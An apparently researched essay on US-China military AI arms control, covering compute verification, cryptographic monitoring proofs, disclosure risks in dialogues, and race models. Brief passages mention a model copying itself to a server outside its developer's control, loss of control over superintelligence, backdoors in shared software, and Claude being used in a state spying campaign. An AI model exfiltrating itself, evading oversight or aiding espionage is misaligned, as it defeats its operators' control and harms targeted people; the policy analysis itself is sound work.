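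A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed to limits in the 1970s. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe say missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, since armies had moved their missiles into underground silos while space rockets still flew from large open launch sites. Both explanations could be right, but one case isn't enough to tell which change mattered more.

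Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, but it wasn't one of the 24 technologies, and different parts of an AI system present different problems.

Model weights are the numbers that a network learns during training and that determine what it does. The weights of a general language model can be identical whether a student or an intelligence analyst is using it, so they are very hard to classify as civilian or military. They are also unusually risky to show to an inspector. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that anyone with access can copy and distribute weights without the physical constraints that apply to nuclear material. An inspector who copied the weights would have the working system. The weights of a specialised target-finder are easier to identify as military, because a tester can check whether the system recognises pictures of tanks, but the same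 test would reveal which tanks it misses.

Software in a drone is also hard to check. Inspectors can count drones and measure their range, but compliance with a rule requiring human approval depends on code that the owner could change after the inspectors leave. The AUKUS partners have already retrained target-finding models during flight. In arms control, trained experts usually compare physical measurements with an objective standard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that AI has no equivalent that could detect harmful behaviour in advance, and that methods for interpreting neural networks aren't mature enough to settle a dispute between experts.

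Large computing clusters are the most promising target for inspectors. A cluster with thousands of advanced chips takes up a large building and needs a lot of power and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that outsiders can detect a site once its computing power is equal to that of around 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. But it relies on one analysis for this number and acknowledges that researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough.

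Data centres are easy to identify from the outside, but it is hard to tell what their chips are doing, because the same cluster may run commercial products, scientific research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors could stay out of military sites, as they did under the nuclear deal with Iran. They monitored reactors and centrifuge plants extensively, but not the bases suspected of explosives testing. A similar arrangement for AI would leave armies free to train models in their own data centres.

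A limit on computing would also miss much of military AI. It could cover the largest training runs, but software small enough to run on a drone might need only a tiny fraction of that computing. The easiest limit to monitor therefore does not directly address the decisions about targets that worry many governments.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring technology could make states less willing to accept monitoring. He imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain amount of computing before it begins. A joint technical body would check their records and could ask for access to a site. He assumes both countries want such an agreement, which may not be true if either expects a lasting lead.

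To check a declaration, monitors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what traffic enters and leaves. They could also use the answers to work out how fast the country can assemble computing power for an emergency and which sites do national-security work. AI makes this easier because it can combine the records with satellite images and data on hiring and power use. In ten years, AI might also extract more from stored records than anyone can today, so a government has to consider what future systems could reveal.

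Daley describes a feedback loop in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict the data it provides. The monitors are then less certain about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand more access. This increases the fear of spying, and the argument starts again with both sides more suspicious. Technical evidence can't settle how much uncertainty is acceptable, as the superpowers found in 1963, when the United States wanted seven nuclear test inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three.

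There is some evidence that verifiers have reason to seek more access. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that power readings alone limit hidden computing only weakly, and that the limit becomes much tighter when the verifier has more access to the work.

Jane Vaynman raised a similar concern in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), a paper about using AI to monitor other weapons. She argues that states need "demonstrable control" over what monitors collect. A host can decide where a human inspector goes but can't stop the inspector from looking around, or find out afterwards what the inspector remembers. A camera with a fixed view and resolution is easier to trust. AI makes control hard to demonstrate, because states keep their algorithms secret and nobody can be sure what the software will infer. States might therefore accept old,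 familiar equipment more readily than the best available.

Better spying can also make a deal easier. If AI helps the United States learn more from satellite images, the United States can use it whether or not China signs anything. In the model, this raises τc, the chance of detection without inspectors, and makes the simplest kind of deal easier. Daley's loop applies to information that a state would hand over only under an agreement. The missile talks of the 1980s also show that negotiators can sometimes avoid the loop by designing a narrower inspection. No agreement of the kind Daley imagines exists, so we can't yet know which effect would be larger.

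### Verification with minimal disclosure

Cryptography offers the most hopeful answer. According to an article in Lawfare, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct without showing the data. The United States and China might use this to check each other's compliance without revealing their secrets. Daley calls the general goal "filterability", which means the inspected state can separate evidence of compliance from everything else and check what the monitors received.

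*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the cables of a data centre. It proposes a device that computes a hash of all the data entering or leaving. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, but that nobody can practically turn back into the original. The verifier receives only the fingerprints and later picks some at random. The operator must then produce the matching data inside a secure facility, where computers check the data without showing them to the verifier.

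Random checks make large-scale lying risky. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. The two states also don't have to rely on a shared chip that either might have tampered with. Optical splitters let the operator see exactly what the verifier receives and confirm that nothing extra is leaking.

Cankaya and colleagues have produced only a design so far, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving through the cables, but it does not directly prevent the work. It also needs physical monitoring of the building, so some of the original inspection problem remains. The researchers designed it for data centres that serve chatbots to outside customers, whereas a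 military centre might send out very little data.

Another proposal, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, relies on how predictable a model's output is. The operator has to show that a permitted computation would have produced roughly the same text that left the building. The better the permitted computation predicts that text, the less information the text can carry from any other computation.

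Some verification methods limit how much information they reveal. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor in a sealed computing environment examines private code and answers the verifier's questions. Limiting the number of questions keeps the leak to about 80 bits per session, enough for ten letters of ordinary text. But even a small leak can expose an important secret. A single bit can reveal whether a drone can still find targets when an enemy jams its signals.

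*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a system for proving that a commercial AI service ran its model as claimed, shows how much can remain visible even with strong cryptography. Its zero-knowledge proofs reveal only that the claim is true, apart from a stated list of exceptions that includes response times, amounts of use, model updates and declared outages. Commercial services already give customers much of this information, but armies don't, and Daley warns that outage patterns could reveal how reliable a country's computing is.

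Proofs about training are harder than proofs about a single answer. An earlier project described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute had not gone beyond logistic regression, a simple statistical method. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that proofs about training can work for the largest models. They estimate that the approach could be ready in about three years, but list thirteen open problems. They also note that current rules based on training compute depend on developers reporting honestly.

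This work has shown that a state could prove certain facts about large-scale computing while revealing much less than an ordinary inspection would, but not that the proofs would survive a determined attack by a rival government. Daley, who mentions a study that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, draws the same distinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-funded states. *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or respond to a violation.

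False alarms are another difficulty because any complicated network of sensors and software will sometimes malfunction. Coe and Vaynman left them out of their main model but noted that a high rate would make a deal harder to sustain, since a state that complied might still be punished. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends testing for typical errors first and agreeing in advance on how much more a state must disclose after each unexplained alarm. A genuine fault could therefore force an honest state to reveal more.

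Nuclear researchers have worked on a similar problem, how to confirm that a warhead is real without revealing its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an experiment in which a method of this kind distinguished highly enriched uranium from a fake made of depleted uranium, without revealing other isotopic information. Yet no state has tried to verify the dismantling of another's warheads under an arms control agreement. A working method for AI might also go unused.

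Even so, Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that investing in verification now can reduce the costs and security concerns of a future agreement. Daley wants AI laboratories, chip makers, security specialists and independent scientists to test what each method detects and what information it leaks before governments settle their negotiating positions. They could begin with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. The absence of technical experts may be a cause of shallow cooperation as well as a result of it, because governments have less reason to risk deeper cooperation if the people who could build a less revealing inspection stay out of the discussion.

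## What could a rival learn from talks or joint research, and which topics are safer?

Engineers from rival states would have to talk to each other to design a less revealing inspection, and those talks could leak information too. Participants know things their governments want to keep secret, and they can reveal some of them without mentioning a classified document.

### How a conversation can leak

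*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) examines two risks of unofficial US-China dialogues on advanced AI. The first is proliferation, the spread of information about how to build AI with greater offensive or dual-use capability. The second is unintended capabilities disclosure, the spread, against a government's wishes, of information about how capable a country's or company's offensive or dual-use AI already is. Such information can help a rival plan.

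Their example of proliferation is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that makes language models safer. People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. They can use this to teach a chatbot to refuse to write malware. But the method teaches whatever the raters reward, so it also makes a model generally better at following instructions, which armies also want.

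Suppose an American engineer at a dialogue explains how her company reduced its model's harmful answers, including how it picks its raters and which comparisons are most useful for training. A Chinese engineer takes the advice home, and his laboratory uses it to train a model that writes better code. A military customer then uses that model to look for security flaws in other countries' networks, even though nobody at the meeting talked about weapons. The basic method has been public for years, so only unpublished refinements like these would be worth protecting.

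Participants may disclose information on purpose, because they think candour will build trust, or by accident, because listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker chooses to talk about. If someone mentions that a company has started testing its models for a particular danger, the others may conclude that its models are close to posing it. If one delegation talks mostly about AI-enabled cyberattacks, the other may suspect that it has seen a model get much better at hacking. Guest and Williams point out that such guesses may be wrong.

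A rival could use even a vague impression of this kind. A rival that learned American cyber defences were very good might invest in more sophisticated attacks or compete in another area. If it learned that the AI running a power grid was fragile, it would know what to attack. Uncertainty can also deter a government, which may act more boldly if it knows exactly what its opponent has.

All of this is plausible, but Guest and Williams give no example of a dialogue that leaked information in either way. They also don't discuss spying on the participants, which could happen whatever is on the agenda.

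### Four risks in joint research

Joint research goes further than talks because the two sides produce something together and may share computers or models. Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks.

Cooperation could advance the global frontier, making everyone's AI more capable, including in dangerous ways. A state that hoped to have those capabilities to itself would lose that advantage. Cooperation could also help the rival more than the state that is ahead, because a weaker laboratory might learn a lot from a stronger one and have little to teach in return.

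Joint research could expose sensitive information about subjects other than AI, such as a country's digital infrastructure. Researchers need to know that infrastructure in detail to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to it. A hostile participant could also use the cooperation to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software or misusing shared computers.

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of technical research against these risks.

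| Research area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

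Protocols are the safest topic because they mostly record good practice that both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems. The main danger is political, since states and companies sometimes push for international standards that favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues mention telecommunications standards that Chinese firms promoted and China then applied to foreign companies, though they consider such abuse the exception.

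Verification mechanisms are a relatively safe topic because a verifier checks a claim that somebody has already made. An evaluator might try to find out what data went into a model, while a verifier is given a model and a named dataset and only has to confirm or reject the claim that developers trained the model on that dataset. However, some methods require detailed knowledge of a country's chips, and a dishonest partner could build in a flaw that would later let it fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

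This rating is good because developing a way to monitor a treaty limit reveals less than using it, when an inspector can learn a lot. American and Chinese engineers could build a prototype on ordinary commercial chips without either side learning what the other keeps in its military data centres. Most of the secrets become relevant only when someone wants to install the device there.

Evaluations are harder to share because testers often try to get a model's best possible performance. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Testers can use that instruction to find out how dangerous a model could be, but developers can also use it to improve the model. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on exchanges among government AI safety institutes, raises the same problem and adds that every extra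 recipient increases the chance of a leak. Anyone who wants a model with a dangerous skill can also use a precise test of that skill as a target.

Shared infrastructure has the worst ratings because a computing cluster built for safety research can also train harmful systems. The one offsetting benefit is that each partner can watch what the other does on the shared machines.

The researchers based these ratings on their judgement, not on a count of past leaks. The ratings are also fairly close together, and none is worse than moderate. The choice of project within an area may well matter more than the area itself. For example, testing whether a chatbot gives biased answers and testing whether it can hack into a power station are both evaluations, but only the second needs information that a government would classify.

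### Would a leak speed up an arms race?

If each side learns how capable the other is, both might cut corners to get ahead. Formal models of technology races disagree about whether this would happen, mostly because of one assumption.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

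For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1.8, the paper's formulas give a 10% risk of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability. The risk is 40% if each team knows only its own capability, and about 45% if each knows both.

When everything is public, the danger depends on the gap between the teams. The leader sets its safety at the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, because at that level the other team gains nothing by cutting its precautions to catch up. With e = 1, a leader 0.9 ahead runs a 10% risk of disaster, and a leader 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its opponent is weak too.

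Even in this model, openness can be safer than private knowledge when enmity (e) is low and capability (μ) matters little. If e and μ are both 0.5, making everything public lowers the risk from 78% to 67%.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep most of this set-up but drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, luck also matters. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, then

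Pr(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is a parameter called decisiveness. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 88% if m is 10 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100% and the model approaches the earlier one.

Luck changes the effect of openness because cutting precautions no longer guarantees victory. A state that learns its rival is close has less reason to cut them, and two states that learn they are far apart both face less pressure to do so. In one simulation with high enmity, public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge only when m was above about 6, the value at which a state with a lead of 0.2 wins roughly 77% of the time.

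Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects in the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and discovered that the Soviets had 4, so better information might have prevented some of the rush. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had the opposite effect, because it showed the Americans that they were close behind, and they sped up. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence about which effect is more common.

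It is hard to say which result fits military AI. An army that improves an existing target-finder can probably predict its progress quite well, which suggests high decisiveness. But such work has no end point, whereas in both models one competitor wins. The models also compare complete knowledge with private knowledge, and a careless remark over dinner would leave a rival somewhere between the two. Guest and Williams conclude that national security is a much more robust reason to worry about disclosure than racing is, and that seems right.

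A newer paper, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), models a laboratory that has proof that its AI is dangerous and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, but a rival laboratory may take it as a sign of progress and speed up. This worry has some basis, since OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

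Suppose 60% of the laboratories with such proof are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that a laboratory issuing a warning is advanced. Advanced laboratories lose more if the rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. In the model's equilibrium, exactly 40% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival speeds up after some warnings but not all. If the benefit of reporting then doubles, within limits, there are twice as many warnings and the rival is twice as likely to respond to each one. It therefore speeds up four times as often overall, even though it still thinks there is a 40% chance that each warning comes from an advanced laboratory.

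Ding also finds that if a laboratory's only reason to speak is to prevent a shared accident, its warnings reduce the risk of that accident despite the rival's response, because otherwise it would have stayed silent. The model is about companies, and a defence ministry has enemies who might exploit the danger instead of just catching up. Still, the finding suggests that honest safety warnings can be worth giving despite the drawbacks.

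### Topics that give less away

Guest and Williams consider a topic low-risk if people can discuss it without non-public information about technical details or anyone's capabilities. Much of AI governance meets this standard. Participants can compare ways of assessing a model before release, debate whether a country needs one AI regulator or several, and look for risks that no country can handle alone. They can discuss red lines that no developer should cross, when researchers should withhold a dangerous result, and how to keep dangerous AI from third countries. They can also review published research on how AI systems fail.

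Three kinds of technical safety work pass as well, with some reservations:

- **Multi-agent safety** concerns what happens when AI systems interact. Even simple trading programs can cause trouble together, as they did in the "flash crash" of 2010. The research improves the interaction more than the individual systems.
- **Power aversion** is meant to stop an AI system from acquiring money or influence that it doesn't need. If anything, it makes the system less capable.
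- **Anomaly detection** flags unusual behaviour or unfamiliar inputs. It works as a safeguard and adds little to performance.

A participant could still reveal capabilities by explaining how one of these techniques works on a particular unreleased system.

Guest and Williams divide the abilities that evaluations test into offensive ones, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, and evasive ones, such as a model copying itself to a server outside its developer's control. Testers often prompt or retrain a model to bring out the ability they are testing for, so instructions for testing an offensive ability are partly instructions for producing it. Evasive abilities seem harder to use against another country, because the AI would be escaping its own operators. But this distinction doesn't fully separate safe topics from risky ones. Methods for testing whether a model can act on its own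 may help anyone who wants to build a better AI agent, and some findings apply only to models above a certain level, so a country that shares them implies that it has such a model.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for common ground by comparing 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards and company papers. There was strong agreement that unreliable AI and a lack of transparency towards users were risks. Agreement was moderate on robustness, dangerous capabilities and adversarial testing (red-teaming), and weak on privacy.

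The researchers therefore recommend talks on technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, limited to the safety of commercial products and kept away from national security. They suggest that industry groups work with Chinese companies on labelling AI-generated content, and that track 2 dialogues discuss computing thresholds, the registration of models and the use of AI to test other AI. They would leave tests for dangerous capabilities, and ways to keep such capabilities from non-state actors, to official talks. They set aside topics that would be too sensitive, according to an earlier summary, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025).

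A topic isn't safe to discuss just because both countries agree on it, though. Both want to prevent the theft of model weights, but Guest and Williams cite the details of how developers protect them as an example of what not to share. The comparison is also dated, because its American half relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the United States has since rescinded.

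### Three topics for military talks

Neither list was written for weapons, so military topics need to be checked separately. Shared terms, test procedures and data on known failures are useful topics to check, because each involves disclosing more than the one before.

**Shared terms.** The United States and China have announced a channel for AI incidents but haven't publicly defined what counts as an incident. Bucknall and colleagues suggest agreeing on a definition, how serious an incident must be to be reported, and who should receive which information. Two delegations could do much of this using public examples, such as a drone that keeps flying after losing its radio link, or software that mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle.

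The definitions start to reveal capability when negotiators attach numbers or exceptions to them. If one side insists that a drone flying alone for less than ten minutes is not an incident, the other may guess that the first side's drones often fly alone for about that long. Negotiators could reduce the problem by taking their thresholds from published accidents, or by asking a third party to propose several and then accepting one without explaining why.

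**Test and evaluation procedure.** Armies could safely tell each other that they test in bad weather, use testers who don't work for the manufacturer, and retest after every software update. The statistical methods are already in textbooks. For example, to be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time, testers need 299 trials in a row without a failure.

But a rival can do the same calculation backwards. If an army says that it approves a target-finder after 299 trials without a failure, it has probably revealed that it wants a failure rate below 1%. The rival can then estimate roughly how well every approved system performs, at least under test conditions. Those conditions can also give information away, since an army that tests against one unusual kind of jamming either expects to meet it or has had trouble with it before.

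Sharing good test procedures can also make a rival's systems more capable, because engineers use tests to find out what to improve. Guest and Williams note that a country might prefer its rivals to be bad at measuring their own offensive AI, since they would find it harder to make plans that rely on it. Better testing might prevent a Chinese drone from hitting the wrong aircraft, but it would also give Chinese commanders more confidence in using the drone.

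Governments seem to treat even test procedures as sensitive. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) observes that states have strategic reasons to hide the tasks, data, models and evaluation standards they use in diplomatic, intelligence and security work. A procedure written for a generic drone would avoid most of this problem if it left blanks for the pass marks and threats, which each army could fill in at home.

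**Data on known failures** is the most revealing of the three topics. An army loses little by admitting to an accident that satellites or journalists have already seen. A count of all its accidents reveals more, because a rival could use it to estimate roughly how often the army uses the system. Sharing the conditions that led to a failure reveals the most, because a rival could exploit them, just as it could exploit a drone's inability to detect a certain kind of netting.

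Waiting until engineers have fixed the fault would help, but perhaps less than it seems. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* warns that ministries and allies that use the same vendors or related models may share the same failures. A fault the Americans had fixed in one drone might remain in another, or in a British system built on the same model. The model's supplier may also not want to publicise the failures, and its contract may forbid it from doing so.

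Disclosing a failure can also reveal progress. If an army reports that its swarm of 200 drones lost coordination, a rival learns that the army can launch a swarm that large.

### Are the safest topics worth discussing?

A sceptic could say that these topics are safe because discussing them requires no secret knowledge, and that such talks will rarely prevent an accident. The military examples support this. Two armies could agree on a glossary without learning that their drones share a dangerous fault. Sharing failure data would reveal the fault, but that is the information they have most reason to hide.

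Guest and Williams accept part of this objection. They say that talks on red lines and on pathways to catastrophe might be more productive if participants could describe what they had seen in unreleased systems, but they don't address how much risk this would justify. They answer that even a government that puts secrecy first can still have many useful conversations. Experts can examine each other's claims about danger and correct the belief that the other side doesn't take the danger seriously. Low-risk talks may also lead to institutions that can do more.

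The other researchers also leave the question open. Bucknall and colleagues didn't assess the benefits of cooperating in each area, and they say that higher risk is no reason to avoid cooperating on evaluations or infrastructure altogether. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that common ground is not necessarily where dialogue would be most valuable. So the lists can help someone choose an agenda that a security official would approve, but not judge whether the meeting would be worth holding.

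Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, they argue that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often has "little to no competitive cost", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies. Yet their priorities include harder tests of offensive cyber abilities, a kind of evaluation that Bucknall and colleagues consider sensitive. American and Chinese researchers can coordinate by agreeing that such tests are urgent and then developing them separately, without either side having to show the other a test.

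Joint work on such tests is still uncommon. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes participation in joint international assessments of frontier risks as limited. Security concerns could explain this, but so could a lack of money, staff or interest.

Which topics are safer depends largely on whether a government fears its rival's accidents more than its attacks. Guest and Williams mention that even offensive tests might be worth sharing with a rival that was likely enough to cause an accident and unlikely enough to use the capability on purpose. Both governments might reach that conclusion about chatbots and biological weapons, since neither wants a terrorist to succeed. They seem much less likely to reach it about target-finding software, because each army builds it expecting that the other might be the target.

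## Do governments hold back for reasons other than secrecy?

Fear of exposing secrets explains why a government would turn inspectors away, but not why the United States and China both declined in February 2026 to sign the A Coruña summit document, which provided for no inspectors and let each government withhold whatever it considered sensitive. A government might also hold back because it expects to stay ahead if there are no limits, because its generals refuse to discuss the subject, or because it assumes the other side will cheat. It might have nobody ready to run the talks, or think arms control is the wrong approach to software. Each of these reasons would lead a government to behave differently, so the record can help to tell them apart.

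### The advantage of staying ahead

A state that cares about relative gains judges a deal by how it changes the balance with its rival, even if the deal would make both countries safer. Such a state has little reason to accept limits if it expects a lasting lead. If relative gains are the main obstacle, we would expect the leader to resist limits, the follower to propose them, and the leader to become more willing to accept them as its lead shrinks.

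American behaviour in 2026 fits the first prediction. In a clip that opens Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, President Trump says, "We are leading China by a lot." He was reluctant to add new guardrails at the September summit because he wanted to preserve that lead. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) set out this reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that China favours limits partly because it is behind in large general-purpose models and the hardware that runs them, and that it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up.

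China fits this pattern less well. As the follower, it should want limits, and it does support a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. This may be because China expects to catch up and doesn't want limits that would stop it. In early 2024, Magnier's *Nuclear weapons and poison pills* reported that each government was wary of helping the other by restricting its own capabilities.

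The evidence on a shrinking lead is harder to interpret. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmarks by about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released a new model in September. Over the same months, the United States went from holding no formal AI talks with China to agreeing on a dialogue and an incident channel. But Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April could also explain the timing. Anthropic considered the model too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly, and ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes how members of the administration then began to think some regulation might be wise. The benchmarks also measure commercial models, which may be a poor guide to what either military has.

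The prediction is less accurate over a longer period. The United States endorsed the summit documents of 2023 and 2024, when its lead was probably larger, and refused to sign in 2026. So the size of the lead can't be the whole explanation, and a president's view of how to keep that lead seems to matter at least as much.

### Would both countries prefer restraint?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race can be a mistake even for the leader. They write only about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Americans who want to race for it assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what would follow.

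A race to build superintelligence would risk war. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to sabotage or attack an American project before it was finished. A system able to overpower a great power's armed forces would also threaten its own country if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, whoever ran it would have enormous power at home, probably too much for a democracy to survive. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state should prefer to hold back as long as the other does, and would race only if it expected the other to race. They call this a trust dilemma.

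It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. A state that is confident of its lead may not even want mutual restraint. The table gives invented values for one state, where higher numbers are better.

| Outcome | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Confident leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 | 2 |
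| This state races, its rival holds back | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| This state holds back, its rival races | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. If being left behind were a disaster, worth −6 instead of 1, the state would have to be about 89% sure. Reliable inspections could provide that confidence, but they would not persuade the confident leader, which prefers a race to mutual restraint. It might hold back only in return for a concession on another subject, such as trade.

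Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. Dodge and Hochberg think the uses of AI in general are hard to tell apart, because one model could do legal work, write scam emails and help biologists in one day, and an inspector would see no difference. Katzke and Futerman may be right about one enormous project in a known building, but a government that wanted to hide such a project could run it in data centres that also served commercial customers.

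AI may also not give any state a decisive advantage. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very capable AI would not make a nuclear first strike reliable, because nobody could test the strike in the real world and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. In the same collection, Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so fear of a first strike could cause a war even if the strike would have failed.

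The trust dilemma applies to only a small part of military AI. A better target-finding system does not threaten a nuclear deterrent, and an army that lost control of one could face a serious accident but not the loss of the country. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that rivals can keep up when capabilities improve gradually, and they distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of keeping a general technological lead. In drones, intelligence software and other ordinary military AI, the United States looks more like a confident leader than a state waiting for reassurance.

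### The Chinese military's refusals

Gregory Allen was director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. In 2022 he revealed in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* that the Pentagon had twice asked the Chinese military for talks on reducing the risks of AI while he was there. Both times the Chinese refused to put the subject on the agenda.

Allen argues that the Chinese military had little to gain. Chinese officials and state newspapers were already winning praise abroad for calling for rules on military AI, and the United States was already publishing much about its own safety work. China could enjoy both benefits without answering any questions. The structure of the Chinese state also makes it easier for the military to stay out. The armed forces belong to the Communist Party, not the government, so the foreign ministry can't speak for them with much authority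 when it calls for rules at the United Nations.

If Allen is right, Chinese leaders should keep calling for cooperation on AI while the subject stays out of military talks. Events in the autumn of 2026 fit this. On 16 September, Defence Minister Dong Jun called for international cooperation on AI at a security forum in Beijing (Hürriyet Daily News, *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead*). On 2–3 November, the Chinese and US militaries met in Washington for the fourth meeting of their working group on crisis communication and prevention. China's defence ministry said they had discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, and the Pentagon's account mentions additional channels for managing a crisis (Newsroom America, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026). Two weeks later, the two militaries met in Shanghai to review their rules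 for encounters at sea and in the air (Global Times, *China, US militaries hold working group meeting*, 2026). None of these accounts of the two meetings mentions AI.

The accounts are only a few paragraphs long, so the officers may have discussed AI without announcing it. Or the Americans may not have raised it. But the meetings show that the Chinese military will discuss preventing accidents with American forces, which makes the absence of AI from the accounts more noticeable.

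The evidence for the refusals comes from one former American official, and the Chinese military doesn't appear to have published its own account. Its officers don't all think alike. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, wrote in 2020 that the two countries would almost certainly need more rules on AI. Secrecy may have played some part in the refusals, since a military with poor testing has as much to hide as one with excellent weapons. Still, the Chinese military refused to discuss the subject at all, when it could have accepted a meeting and declined to answer particular questions.

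### Distrust on both sides

Dodge and Hochberg make the bluntest American case against trusting China, writing that "Beijing intends to cheat". In their view, American law would force American companies to obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's conduct after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's during the Cold War.

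Dodge and Hochberg also think an agreement could help a country that breaks it. Under Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology, some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. Their recent example is a spying campaign against about 30 targets, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude to carry out 80–90% of the work. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025, less than four months after China's premier had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. The campaign is good evidence that China will use AI against other countries, but weaker evidence about whether it would break a treaty on AI. For that, they rely mainly on China's record in trade agreements.

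Other American critics, summarised by ChinaFile, expect Beijing to use AI talks as a pretext for complaining about export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips and other technology to China. Chinese writers do want those controls eased. In a paper for the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP, 2026), Su Liuqiang of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies listed China's priorities for the May summit as trade, technology and Taiwan, and hoped that Washington would relax its controls. Dong made a more general criticism in September, warning against a "zero-sum mindset" and exclusive blocs.

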